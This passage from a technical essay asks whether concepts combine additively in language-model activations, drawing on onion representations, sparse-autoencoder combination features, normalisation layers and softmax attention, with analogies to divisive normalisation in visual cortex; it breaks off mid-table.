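In a circular feature, a vector's length can still represent strength. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found networks in which length instead represents a token's position in the sequence. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time into a single running vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Networks with 48 or 64 units stored every token in much the same way, but at a much smaller scale for later tokens.

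For example, let "cat" be (1, 0) and "dog" be (0, 1), and suppose the network scales the second token's vector to a tenth of its usual length. Then "cat dog" becomes (1, 0.1), and "dog cat" becomes (0.1, 1). To repeat "cat dog", the network outputs the largest item, "cat", and subtracts its vector. This leaves (0, 0.1), so it outputs "dog" next. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

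The researchers tested this by editing the stored vector to replace one token with another, scaling the change according to the token's position. Networks with 64 units then produced the edited sequence correctly 87 per cent of the time. Replacing a separate subspace for each position never worked at this size, but it always worked in networks with 1,024 units. Networks therefore seem to use separate directions for different positions when they have enough units.

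The reply about planes does not help here, because the same token uses the same direction in every position. The stored vector is still a sum. "Cat in first place" contributes (1, 0) whatever comes second, and "dog in second place" contributes (0, 0.1) whatever comes first. But this encoding breaks the rule that a longer vector means more of the same concept, and a linear probe cannot read each position.

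Such a code could also be mistaken for normalisation, although it does not divide the response to "dog" by the activity of a pool. "Dog" alone gives (0, 1), but in "cat dog" it contributes only a tenth of that, much as a weak grating contributes less when it appears with a strong one.

No one has shown that large language models use onion representations. Transformers can access earlier tokens through attention, so they have less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector. Csordás and colleagues suspect that pressure to store many features in a limited space could still produce similar representations.

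### Features for combinations

In the same experiment, networks with 256 units learned a different solution. Replacing the subspace for a single token worked 18 per cent of the time, while replacing the subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens worked 97 per cent. These networks seem to store "cat followed by dog" as one item, whose vector need not be the sum of any vectors they store for "cat" and "dog".

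Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, looked for such combinations in language models. Their example is Starbucks, which is more than a text about stars and coffee. They extended the decoder of a sparse autoencoder so that a pair of active features can contribute a vector of its own:

f(x) ≈ b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ.

The vector bᵢⱼ appears only when both strengths are above zero, and it can point outside the plane spanned by aᵢ and aⱼ. The full method also includes triples.

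Across four models, a single feature from the extended autoencoder classified texts about 8 percentage points better on average than one from an ordinary autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini also gave 12 per cent of 70,000 pairs a score above 0.9 for matching the combined meaning of their two parts.

But the extra terms for pairs did not make the reconstructions more accurate. The error rose slightly in one comparison on GPT-2 (from 0.52 to 0.55) and one on Gemma-2-2B (from 1.59 to 1.65). If activations differed greatly from a sum, these terms should have reduced the error, unless the ordinary autoencoder had already given the important combinations their own entries. The steering test also gives little evidence for combination vectors, because Koromilas and colleagues added only the two ordinary vectors, aᵢ + aⱼ. Adding the vectors for "Canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 complete a sentence about a pipeline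 with "Keystone", which suggests later layers can produce the combination from a sum of its parts.

### Months that interact

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, have more direct evidence. Their prompts say that a conference runs between January 13 and March 13, and that this is the same time as between May 13 and another date. The model should answer July. The researchers tried every combination of the three months A, B and C, and divided the activation at the last token exactly into

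a(A, B, C) = mean + hA + hB + hC + hAB + hBC + hCA + hABC.

The term hA is the average activation for a given first month, minus the overall mean. The pair term hAB is the average activation for a given first and second month, minus the overall mean, hA and hB. The last term, hABC, is what remains. If the months' contributions simply added, the three pair terms and hABC would be zero.

In the earlier network with one unit for each coloured shape, for example, the activation for a red circle is (1, 0, 0, 0). Adding the mean and the separate effects of colour and shape gives (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25). Subtracting this sum from the activation leaves the interaction, (0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25).

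Llama-3.1-8B had the correct month among its top three guesses 85 per cent of the time. Removing hAB around layers 15 to 17, or hABC from about layer 18 onward, sharply reduced this accuracy. In those later layers, keeping only the mean and hABC gave better accuracy than leaving the model unchanged, so the separate effects of the months were no longer needed. The researchers repeated the experiments on six other models.

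The interaction terms hBC and hCA also had a clear geometric pattern, but removing them barely affected accuracy. Control experiments suggested that months appearing together in a prompt can produce such patterns even without a task.

The task itself requires colour and shape to interact. If they simply added, a red circle and a green square would have the same total activation as a red square and a green circle, so no weighted sum could score both pictures in the first pair higher than both in the second. Similarly, a sum of three month vectors cannot give the correct calendar month the highest score in every case, so the model has to combine the months in some other way before its output step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same advantage in the brain, where neurons that mix variables nonlinearly add dimensions to the population's activity and make linear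 classification easier.

### Can a longer list of concepts rescue the sum?

Those who think concepts add can treat "the answer is July" as another concept with its own vector. The activation is then a sum again, because the definition of additivity lets a concept's strength depend on the text in any way. But the vectors for January, March and May no longer predict the activation for the three together.

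How serious this drawback is depends on how many combinations need their own vectors. A dictionary of 16,384 entries has about 134 million possible pairs. However, Koromilas and colleagues found non-negligible interactions in only 292,361 of the 50 million pairs of the most active features in GPT-2, or about 0.6 per cent. Their method could miss some interactions because it restricts them to a small number of shared patterns, but the result suggests that most pairs do not need a separate vector.

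Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied the same problem through behaviour. They kept or removed sets of autoencoder features and tried to predict the effect on the model's answers. Fairly simple descriptions predicted it well, but including effects of pairs improved the ranking of new combinations in all 18 settings. The activations themselves may still have added, because later layers can respond nonlinearly to an exact sum.

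### Comparison with plaid cells

A combination feature resembles a plaid cell in mouse V1, because both can move the joint response out of the plane spanned by the single responses. Suppose the single responses are A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0), and the combination feature adds (0, 0, 1). The joint response is then (1, 1, 1), which is about 35 degrees out of the plane.

The angle is larger if the responses to the parts also shrink. If those responses average, the joint response is (0.5, 0.5, 1) and the angle is about 55 degrees. This happens to match the median that Tring and Ringach measured in mice, where neurons that respond strongly to gratings do tend to respond weakly to plaids. In a transformer, the vectors for the parts stay in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels them, so a combination vector of the same length could produce a smaller angle.

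A plaid cell is also a single neuron, whereas a combination feature can be spread across every entry of the residual stream. Some entries would then exceed the sum and others would fall short, so their normalisation indices could average close to zero even though the angle was large.

Circles and onion representations would not affect the angle in this way. Any weighted sum of two concept vectors lies in the plane they span, whether the concepts are a weekday and French or "cat" and "dog". An angle much larger than expected from noise would therefore suggest a combination feature, or a context that turns a concept's vector in a new direction.

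### Concepts that change with context

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) found that the shapes of features are similar across models but change with context. The circle that represents the weekdays mostly moves as a whole when the surrounding text changes, which is consistent with addition. More abstract concepts may be less stable.

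*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The researchers then replayed conversations in which an AI claimed to be conscious or described the spiritual power of chakras. For questions about those topics, the probe's readings reversed, so false answers looked more factual than true ones. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. When two AIs in a scripted conversation argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with each speaker.

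Adding a context vector cannot explain the reversal. The probe scores an activation h as w·h + b, so its scores for a true answer and a false one differ by w·(h₁ − h₂). If the conversation added the same vector to both activations, that vector would cancel and the difference would not change. The conversation's effect on the activation must therefore depend on the answer.

This could mean that the direction for "factual" has changed, or that the direction is the same but the model now represents different answers as factual because it is playing a role. The science questions favour the second explanation, since the original probe still works for them in the same conversation. Stories that the model had clearly presented as fiction had much less effect, which also fits the role-playing account that Lampinen and colleagues prefer. If that account is right, the result is compatible with the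 additive claim, because a concept's strength can depend on the whole text.

The steering results are harder to explain this way. Lampinen and colleagues found that adding the same vector could have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation. But they added the vector before the model answered and probed the activation at the answer, so the steering and probing experiments did not test the same representation.

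## What a transformer's normalisation layers do to a sum

Most current transformers divide the residual stream by its overall size before passing it to each attention or feed-forward layer. Division is also the usual explanation for why V1's response to combined stimuli is smaller than the sum of its responses to each one alone. In language models, it prevents concepts from adding linearly, but the effect is usually small, and its size follows from simple geometry.

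The division changes what a layer reads, not the stream itself. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) writes the effect of one block of layers as

new h = h + F(Norm(h)),

where h is the residual stream, Norm is the normalisation layer and F is the attention and feed-forward computation. Two concept vectors can therefore add exactly in the stream while the next layer receives a smaller version of both. A test for addition may give one result on the raw stream and another on the normalised one. Gemma 2 is more complicated because, according to *Angular Steering* (2025), it has normalisation layers after attention and feed-forward layers as well as before them.

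### LayerNorm and RMSNorm beside the cortical equation

Let x be the residual stream at one token, with d entries. LayerNorm turns entry xⱼ into

gⱼ (xⱼ − μ) / √(s² + ε) + βⱼ,

where μ is the mean of the entries and s² is their variance. The model learns a gain gⱼ and an offset βⱼ for each entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the offset:

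gⱼ xⱼ / √(m + ε),

where m is the mean of the squared entries. Apart from ε and the gains, RMSNorm divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by √d. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek models use it, according to Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*.

Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, put LayerNorm and divisive normalisation into one formula:

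output = v / √(σ² + mean of v² over a pool),

where v is a unit's input minus the mean input of a set of units. In LayerNorm, the set and the pool both contain every unit in the layer, and σ is zero. In their version of divisive normalisation, both contain only nearby units, and σ can be positive. The cortical equation for V1, Dⁿ / (σⁿ + Σ Dₖⁿ) times a constant, has no subtraction but otherwise has the same parts.

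| Part | Cortical equation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | None | Mean of the entries | None |
| Pool | Many neurons, sometimes with unequal weights | All entries at one token | All entries at one token |
| Exponent | n, usually 1 to 3.5 | 2, followed by a square root | 2, followed by a square root |
| Constant | σ, often as large as the drive | ε, close to zero | ε, close to zero |
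| Divisor | Can differ between neurons | The same for every entry | The same for every entry |

Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gains are both linear operations, so neither affects whether responses add, although *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) treats the subtraction as the main difference between normalisation in the two fields. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, points out that the neighbouring layers can absorb the subtraction, gains and offsets, which leaves only the division.

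The cortical equation and RMSNorm have different exponents, but with n = 2 the square root of the cortical equation is D / √(σ² + Σ Dₖ²), which has the same form as RMSNorm. *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization* (Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani, 2024) uses this expression for a neuron's voltage and squares it to get the firing rate. A normalised entry in a transformer is therefore more like a voltage than a firing rate, and like a voltage it can be negative.

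The constant in the denominator, σ in the V1 model and ε in a transformer, matters more. A V1 neuron responds almost in proportion to its drive when contrast is far below σ. A transformer has no such range because ε is close to zero. Doubling the whole residual stream leaves the normalised vector unchanged, whereas homogeneity would require it to double.

A single concept is only part of the stream, however, and the rest of the stream does the job of σ. If a concept vector has length s and everything else forms a vector of length B at right angles to it, the concept's length after division is

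s / √(B² + s²).

This is a contrast curve with B in place of σ. For B = 10, doubling s from 3 to 6 nearly doubles the result, from 0.29 to 0.51, but doubling s from 30 to 60 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.99.

### The effect of a second concept

Suppose the stream at one token contains a background vector of length 10, present whatever the text is about, and a concept vector of length 3 at right angles to it. The total length is √(100 + 9), or 10.44, so the concept's length after division is 3/10.44, or 0.287. These figures leave out √d and the gains, which do not affect the comparison. Adding a second concept of length 3, at right angles to both, raises the total length to √118, or 10.86. The first concept's length after division then falls to 0.276, or 0.96 times its earlier value.

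| Background | First concept | Second concept | Total length before and after | Factor on the first concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 10.44, 10.86 | 0.96 |
| None | 3 | 3 | 3, 4.24 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 10.44, 14.46 | 0.72 |

In general, the factor is √(1 − p), where p is the second concept's share of the total squared length. That share is about 8 per cent in the first row, 50 per cent in the second and 48 per cent in the third. A concept with a small share hardly affects the others, while one with a half share shrinks everything else by nearly a third. Exact averaging, with a factor of one half, would require two equal concepts pointing in the same direction, with no background.

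The vectors need not be at right angles, so a second concept in a transformer can point partly against the background and make the total shorter. The cortical equation rules this out, because drives in V1 are never negative and a second grating can only add to the pool. If a second concept of length 3 points directly against the background in the first row, the total length falls from 10.44 to 7.62, and after division the first concept is 1.37 times as long as it was without the second. Facilitation in a transformer is therefore not, by itself, evidence against normalisation.

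In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) analysed how normalisation affects attention. A token's vector might contain one part for its position and another for its word. An attention layer that needs only the position receives that part divided by the length of the whole vector, so the strength of the position signal also depends on the word. They proved that this interference disappears only if each part always has the same length and the parts are at right angles. Position could meet this condition because every token has one, but a concept that appears in only some texts cannot, because the length of its part varies.

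In practice, the interference may do little harm. When Menary and colleagues changed vector lengths by up to about 10 per cent in transformers trained to add numbers, attention switched to the wrong token about 1 per cent of the time.

Because of the same division, a very strong steering vector can almost eliminate the prompt's effect on the output, much as a faint grating almost disappears from the cat V1 response beside a strong one. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that as the vector's strength grows, the model's output scores approach those that the normalised steering vector would produce alone. Later layers cannot restore the prompt's influence, because they read normalised inputs and so add only limited amounts to the stream. In experiments on language models, the increase in prediction error levelled off at high strengths,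 as the proof implies.

A normalisation layer can also limit steering at ordinary strengths. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that vectors added at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than those added at neighbouring layers. Adding a vector just after the normalisation at the start of layer 25 largely fixed the problem. This identifies the normalisation layer as the cause, but does not show how much of the effect comes from its division and how much from its gains.

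### Lengths in real models

Concepts in real models may be closer to the first row of the table or to the other two, depending on their share of the squared length. Most measurements cover the whole stream instead of individual concept vectors, so they give only indirect evidence.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured lengths at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. In the later layers of its four main models, the standard deviation was at most 8.5 per cent of the mean, and across eight models it was at most 14.6 per cent. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) also found fairly steady lengths in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models. Lengths varied much more in Gemma, and Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to Gemma's additional normalisation layers.

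The divisor has a standard deviation of 8.5 per cent, so it changes a fixed concept vector by roughly that much from one text to another. A factor of 0.96 is well within this range, but a factor of 0.71 would require the stream to become 41 per cent longer, which is almost five standard deviations. Normalisation layers alone are therefore unlikely to cause anything close to averaging in these models. The main weakness in this argument is that the texts may all contain a similar number of concepts, in which case the spread would understate the effect of adding a concept to a very plain text.

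There is also evidence for a large background vector. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that lengths fall within a narrow band in seven models, and that a few very large entries contribute much of the length but vary little between inputs. Such entries keep the divisor steady, as the background of length 10 does in the example.

The background probably becomes more dominant with depth. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* reports that the average length grew 3.1-fold in GPT-J, 3.7-fold in Pythia and 8.8-fold in Llama over the five layers studied. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude between the first and last layers of many models. If the background in the example grew to 88 while both concepts stayed at 3, the factor would be 0.999. Later layers could maintain a concept's share by adding longer vectors,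 but *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that layer outputs in Llama 3.1 70B become much smaller relative to the stream around the middle of the network and grow again only in the last few layers.

A few tokens are exceptions because their activation vectors are extremely long. These vectors can be ten to a hundred times as long as those of any other token. In GPT-2, the first token of a text usually has one. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) excluded such tokens. A concept vector contributes almost nothing to the squared length at these tokens, so a test for addition should exclude them too.

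The length of an activation vector seems to carry little information about concepts. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models. The probes were about as accurate on normalised activations as on raw ones, and probes that used only the length did little better than guessing. But length still affected how well the models wrote. Under strong steering, making the steered vector 20 per cent longer without changing its direction improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. This may be because later layers add outputs of limited size, which change the direction of a longer vector less.

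### Why one shared divisor cannot leave the span

Write b for the background, A and B for the two concept vectors, and r for the divisor. Multiplying by the gains is linear, so RMSNorm gives

(gb + gA + gB) / r,

where gb is the background with each entry multiplied by its gain, and likewise for gA and gB. Every entry has the same divisor, so the result is just a shorter or longer version of the sum. It stays in the span of the three parts, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. *Angular Steering* describes the same geometry for steering, where adding a vector and then normalising amounts to rotating the activation within the plane of the two.

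This limit is stricter than the one on V1. Neurons in V1 differ in their constants and pools, so a plaid response can leave the plane even if every neuron normalises. A transformer's gains also differ between entries, but they stay the same for every input, so they would create a false angle only if a researcher compared a normalised joint response with unnormalised single responses.

If the joint response is well outside the span, attention or MLP neurons must have caused the departure. An MLP neuron with a threshold can do this in the same way as the MT cell that fired only when both gratings were present. In the example with a background of 10, a neuron that adds the two concepts' lengths after division gets 0.287 from either concept alone and 0.552 from both, so with a threshold of 0.4 it responds only to the pair.

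Zhu and colleagues plotted the inputs of LayerNorm layers against their outputs in models for images and speech. The points for any single token lay on a straight line. In deeper layers, the points for all tokens together formed an S-shaped curve, as if the layer compressed large entries more than small ones. The curve appears because tokens with large entries have larger divisors and therefore flatter lines. The shared-divisor argument still holds at each token, but a vector that mixes entries from several tokens can leave the span.

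### The background has to be in the span

Neuroscientists subtract the activity during a grey screen before they compare responses. In a language model, the natural equivalent is to subtract the activation for a neutral text. This works on the raw stream, but not quite on the normalised one.

Let N₀ be the normalised vector for the background alone, N₁ and N₂ the vectors with one concept added, and N₁₂ the vector with both. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and r₁₂ are the corresponding divisors, then

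N₁₂ = (r₁N₁ + r₂N₂ − r₀N₀) / r₁₂.

With the lengths from the example, the weights are 0.961, 0.961 and −0.921. Exact addition would make them 1, 1 and −1. Subtracting N₀ from every response and rearranging gives

N₁₂ − N₀ = (r₁/r₁₂)(N₁ − N₀) + (r₂/r₁₂)(N₂ − N₀) + kN₀, with k = (r₁ + r₂ − r₀ − r₁₂) / r₁₂.

The last term is left over from the background. It appears because the two concepts shrink the background by different amounts, so subtracting the full N₀ each time does not remove it. In the example k is only 0.0016, so the joint response is slightly outside the plane of the two single responses. Including N₀ in the span removes the discrepancy.

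| Treatment of the background | Angle in the raw stream | Angle after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 11.0° | 11.0° |
| Subtracted | 0° | 0.2° |
| Included in the span | 0° | 0° |

Ignoring the background is the worst mistake, because it gives an angle of 11 degrees even though the vectors add exactly. The error from subtraction grows with the concepts' lengths relative to the background. It is 3 degrees when the background and both concepts have equal lengths, and approaches about 10 degrees when the concepts are much longer. These angles are far below the 55 degrees that Tring and Ringach measured in mice, but they could still be mistaken for a small combination feature.

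For LayerNorm, the vector to include is N₀ minus the offset β, because β appears in all four responses and cancels when the researcher subtracts one from another. Adding a vector to the span can make the angle slightly smaller by chance, but this hardly matters in a stream with thousands of dimensions.

Real backgrounds may also vary between tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction accounted for 96.7 per cent of the variance in GPT-2 activations, but only 3.9 per cent when the first token was left out. In Pythia-160M, leaving out the first token reduced the figure only from 92.4 to 88.2 per cent, so the activations of the other tokens still vary greatly along one direction. Subtracting a single average baseline would remove too much of this direction from some tokens and too little from others. Including the direction in the span allows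 each token to contain any amount of it.

### Softmax attention is a second division

Attention gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight of token t = exp(score of t) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens).

Attention multiplies each token's value vector by a softmax weight and adds up the results. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that softmax has the same form as Heeger's equation, with an exponential in place of the power and no σ. The main difference from RMSNorm is that softmax pools the scores of many tokens, while RMSNorm pools the entries of one token's vector.

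Softmax resembles the averaging and competition found in the brain much more closely than RMSNorm does. Two tokens with equal scores get weights of 0.5 each, so the output is the average of their values. If one score is higher by 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and if it is higher by 4, they are 0.98 and 0.02. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, criticise softmax for confining the output to weighted averages of the values. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) notes that softmax also prevents the model from lowering every weight at once.

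Many attention heads, the units that each compute their own set of weights, give much of their attention to the first token, which can then act as σ. Suppose the first token has a score of 4 and a relevant token has a score of 2. The relevant token's weight is then 0.119, and adding another relevant token with the same score lowers it only to 0.107, or 0.89 times its earlier value. If the first token's score were 0, the same addition would lower the weight from 0.88 to 0.47, or 0.53 times its earlier value. The same head can therefore nearly add its inputs in one text and nearly average them in another.

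An attention head multiplies each value vector by a single weight, so if the values are fixed, its output stays in their span. The combined output of several heads can leave the span of the responses to each token alone, because each head has its own scores and its own divisor. Suppose two heads write to different entries of the output, and each copies a token perfectly when it is the only one. The responses to the two tokens alone are then (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). If the first head weights the tokens equally and the second gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the joint response is (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9), which is about 20 degrees outside the plane spanned by the two single-token responses. This is the transformer's closest equivalent to V1 neurons with different normalisation pools. In a real model, the scores and values also change with the surrounding text, which can move the output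 further.

### Models without normalisation layers

The best way to find out what the division does to a sum is to compare models with and without it. Zhu and colleagues replaced every normalisation layer with Dynamic Tanh, which multiplies each entry by a learned number and passes it through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at −1 and 1. They trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. Each model's final loss, a measure of prediction error, was within 0.01 of the same model's loss with RMSNorm, and average scores on 15 tests were identical to three decimal places. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) later introduced Derf, a similar function that outperformed both LayerNorm and Dynamic Tanh.

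These functions have no pool, so they predict a different pattern of failure. Applying tanh to a tenth of each entry turns the earlier responses A = (8, 0, 4) and B = (0, 8, 4) into (0.66, 0, 0.38) and (0, 0.66, 0.38), and turns their sum into (0.66, 0.66, 0.66). The first two units add exactly, because an input that does not drive a unit cannot suppress it. The third reaches only 0.66 instead of 0.76, which takes the joint response about 4 degrees out of the plane of the two single responses. RMSNorm would instead shrink all three units by the same factor and leave the angle at zero. A Dynamic Tanh model can therefore saturate without anything like cross-orientation suppression, which makes it a useful contrast for tests of pooling but a poor example of a linear model.

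Heimersheim came closer to a linear comparison by replacing the divisor in GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters) with a constant. Earlier work had found that the divisor varied little except at the first token and at end-of-text markers. But fixing every divisor at once broke the model, so the model depended on these small adjustments. Heimersheim therefore removed the normalisation layers one at a time and trained the model briefly after each step. The final loss was 3.00, compared with 2.97 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm.

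Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the removal of LayerNorm to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered collection of texts, the models without LayerNorm had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best version with it. On the unfiltered collection, the largest model without LayerNorm was so overconfident about a few texts that its average loss rose to 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The division seems to protect the model from extreme inputs, even if it contributes little to ordinary predictions.

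Baroni and colleagues also measured how much the division distorts a common interpretation method, which estimates an attention head's direct contribution to a token's score by treating the divisor as fixed. In the original GPT-2 small, the estimates differed from the true effect of removing the head by 49 per cent of the average effect, while in the version without LayerNorm the error was zero.

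Even a nearly constant divisor can produce an error this large when a component contributes much less than the rest of the stream. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and the rest of the stream adds 100. If the head also makes the stream half a per cent longer, the contribution of the rest falls by about 0.5, which cancels half of the head's own effect.

The original GPT-2 also contains neurons that appear to use LayerNorm's division. These "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer affect the scores of all tokens about equally. But they can lengthen the residual stream, so that the division shrinks all the differences between scores and makes the model less certain. This resembles the way a mask suppresses a V1 neuron without driving it. When Baroni and colleagues fixed the outputs of three confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium at their average values, the loss rose in the original model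 but not in the version without LayerNorm. The effect was also much weaker in a control model that kept LayerNorm through the same additional training, so the training explains part of the change.

Normalisation may help mainly during training. Henha Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, trained networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units to recognise clothing in images of varying brightness. The inhibitory units learned to normalise activity much as LayerNorm does, but the networks were as accurate as those with LayerNorm only when the researchers also normalised the error signals used for learning. If normalisation does help mainly during training, that would explain why removing the layers from a trained GPT-2 reduces its performance so little.

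Researchers could give the same pairs of concepts to three versions of GPT-2: the original, one without LayerNorm, and a control with the same additional training. If responses fall short of the sum in the original and the control but not in the version without LayerNorm, the division is the likely cause. If they fall short in all three, attention or MLP neurons are more likely, because the version without LayerNorm still has softmax and nonlinear neurons. Baroni and colleagues have already found one distortion that remains without LayerNorm. Attribution patching, which uses a linear approximation to predict the effect of replacing an activation, was no more accurate after LayerNorm was removed, although many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for its errors.

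## Measurements that separate normalisation from addition

Vision scientists can lay one grating over another without altering either, and can set the contrast of each to any value. Researchers can't control concepts in a text this way, because adding a second concept changes the words, and often the length and word order, and there is no direct way to set how strongly a sentence is about dogs. An experiment on a language model therefore needs substitutes for overlaid stimuli and for contrast. The main candidates are matched prompts and concept vectors added to the activations.

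### Matched prompts

The simplest design uses four prompts that contain neither concept, one of them, or both. For anger and rain, they could be:

| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| No anger | The tall man waited in the hall. | The tall man waited in the rain. |
| Anger | The angry man waited in the hall. | The angry man waited in the rain. |

All four have the same length and word order. If the concepts add, then

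f(both) − f(anger) − f(rain) + f(neither) = 0.

"Tall" and "hall" have meanings of their own, but these cancel because each word appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This is the two-concept version of the method that Arora and colleagues used to find interactions between months. The comparison uses activations at the full stop, because each token receives information only from earlier ones, and "angry" comes before the rain is mentioned.

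Billa's results show how much the matching matters. Across five sets of prompts with different formats and numbers of possible answers, a measure of how easily the model's output step could read a concept correlated with steering success at only 0.18. Across 24 sets with consistent templates and two balanced groups of answers, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.91. Differences in format had hidden a strong relationship, and they could also hide a failure of concepts to add or create the appearance of one.

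Even in well-matched prompts, "rain" is closer to the full stop than "angry", and attention may give it more weight for that reason alone, so half of the prompts should mention the concepts in the opposite order. The two concepts may also suggest a third, since a reader could infer that the man is angry because he is getting wet. The departure from the sum would then be real but specific to that pair, so the experiment needs many pairs.

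Strength is harder to control. "Annoyed", "angry" and "furious" can be ranked, but the words alone don't show whether "furious" is twice as strong as "annoyed". A probe could assign numbers to them, but those numbers would come from the same activations whose additivity is in question.

### Concept vectors at chosen strengths

Steering lets an experimenter vary the strength of each concept separately. The experimenter estimates a vector for anger from the average difference between matched activations, does the same for rain, and adds any multiple of each to the activation for a neutral prompt. Five strengths of each vector, including zero, give 25 combinations. Zayyad and colleagues used a grid of this size for gratings in mice, and *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures* used one in macaques.

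At the layer where the experimenter adds the vectors, the result is a sum by construction, so the measurement has to come later, after at least one normalisation layer and one set of neurons. Steering therefore tests how later layers respond to a sum, while matched prompts test the whole path from text to activation. The two methods could give different results that are both correct, for example if early layers averaged two concepts but later layers responded additively to any vectors they received.

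Steering's main fault is that it can create activations that no text would produce. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that later layers may then fail because they were not trained on such inputs. Saturation at high steering strengths might result from this failure rather than from how the model combines concepts.

One safeguard is to use realistic steering strengths. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests steering vectors at their "natural scale", the size of the activation change between matched prompts. It also compares each vector with others of equal length, including a random vector and one taken from a different task. A test of addition could treat the natural scale as a strength of 1 and take most measurements at or below it. Billa's measure of sensitivity could help to rule out unstable layers.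 It measures how much later layers amplify a random push whose length is 1 per cent of the activation's.

A concept vector may also represent more than its concept. If the angry characters in the prompts are usually men, the vector for anger will partly represent men. Bhattarai and Alhanai studied this problem with artificial activations, where they knew each feature's true direction. They divided the squared length of the estimated vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations. This ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimate matched the true direction, so it could identify poor vectors before an experiment begins.

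### Why known weights do not settle the question

Neuroscientists infer the rule of combination from responses because they cannot read it from the wiring. Sometimes they have to infer even the stage at which suppression occurs. *Release from Cross-Orientation Suppression Facilitates 3D Shape Perception* recounts the finding that masks flickering too fast for cortical neurons to follow still suppress V1 neurons, which suggested that the suppression arises at an earlier stage. In an open-weight language model, every weight is available and the formula for each divisor is exact, so inferring the rule from responses might seem unnecessary.

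The objection is right that a transformer's code shows whether it divides. But the weights alone do not give the size of the effect, which depends on how much of the stream's squared length the other concept makes up. We need activations from real texts to measure that, as well as how much two concept vectors overlap and how many neurons are close to a threshold.

The effects of two changes also need not add, even when the weights are known. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention head that gives half of its attention to each of two tokens with the value 1, and none to a token with the value 0. Its output is 1. Blocking either of the attended tokens sends all the attention to the other, so the output stays at 1. Blocking both reduces it to 0. The separate effects therefore sum to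 zero, while the joint effect is a drop of 1 that can be detected only by blocking both tokens together.

Gradients can mislead in a similar way, even though software can compute them exactly from the weights. In another example from Edin and colleagues, a network multiplies an input of 3 by 4 and by 5, then multiplies the two results to get 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the input once for each path.

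Known weights are still a great advantage, because they allow experiments that are impossible in cortex. A researcher can record a neuron's input before its nonlinear function, or hold a divisor constant. The researcher can also test the neuroscientists' methods on a transformer by comparing the rule inferred from its responses with the one in its code.

### Predictions of four hypotheses

Responses could combine by plain addition, or by addition followed by a divisor that all units share. Each neuron could instead apply its own nonlinear function to a sum, or some units could respond only to the conjunction of two concepts. The predictions below follow from the arithmetic of each rule, assuming that the span includes the background and that the concept vectors are at right angles to the background and to each other.

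| Hypothesis | Angle from the plane | Change of weights with strength | Effect of a concept that does not drive the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0° | None, as both weights stay at 1 | None |
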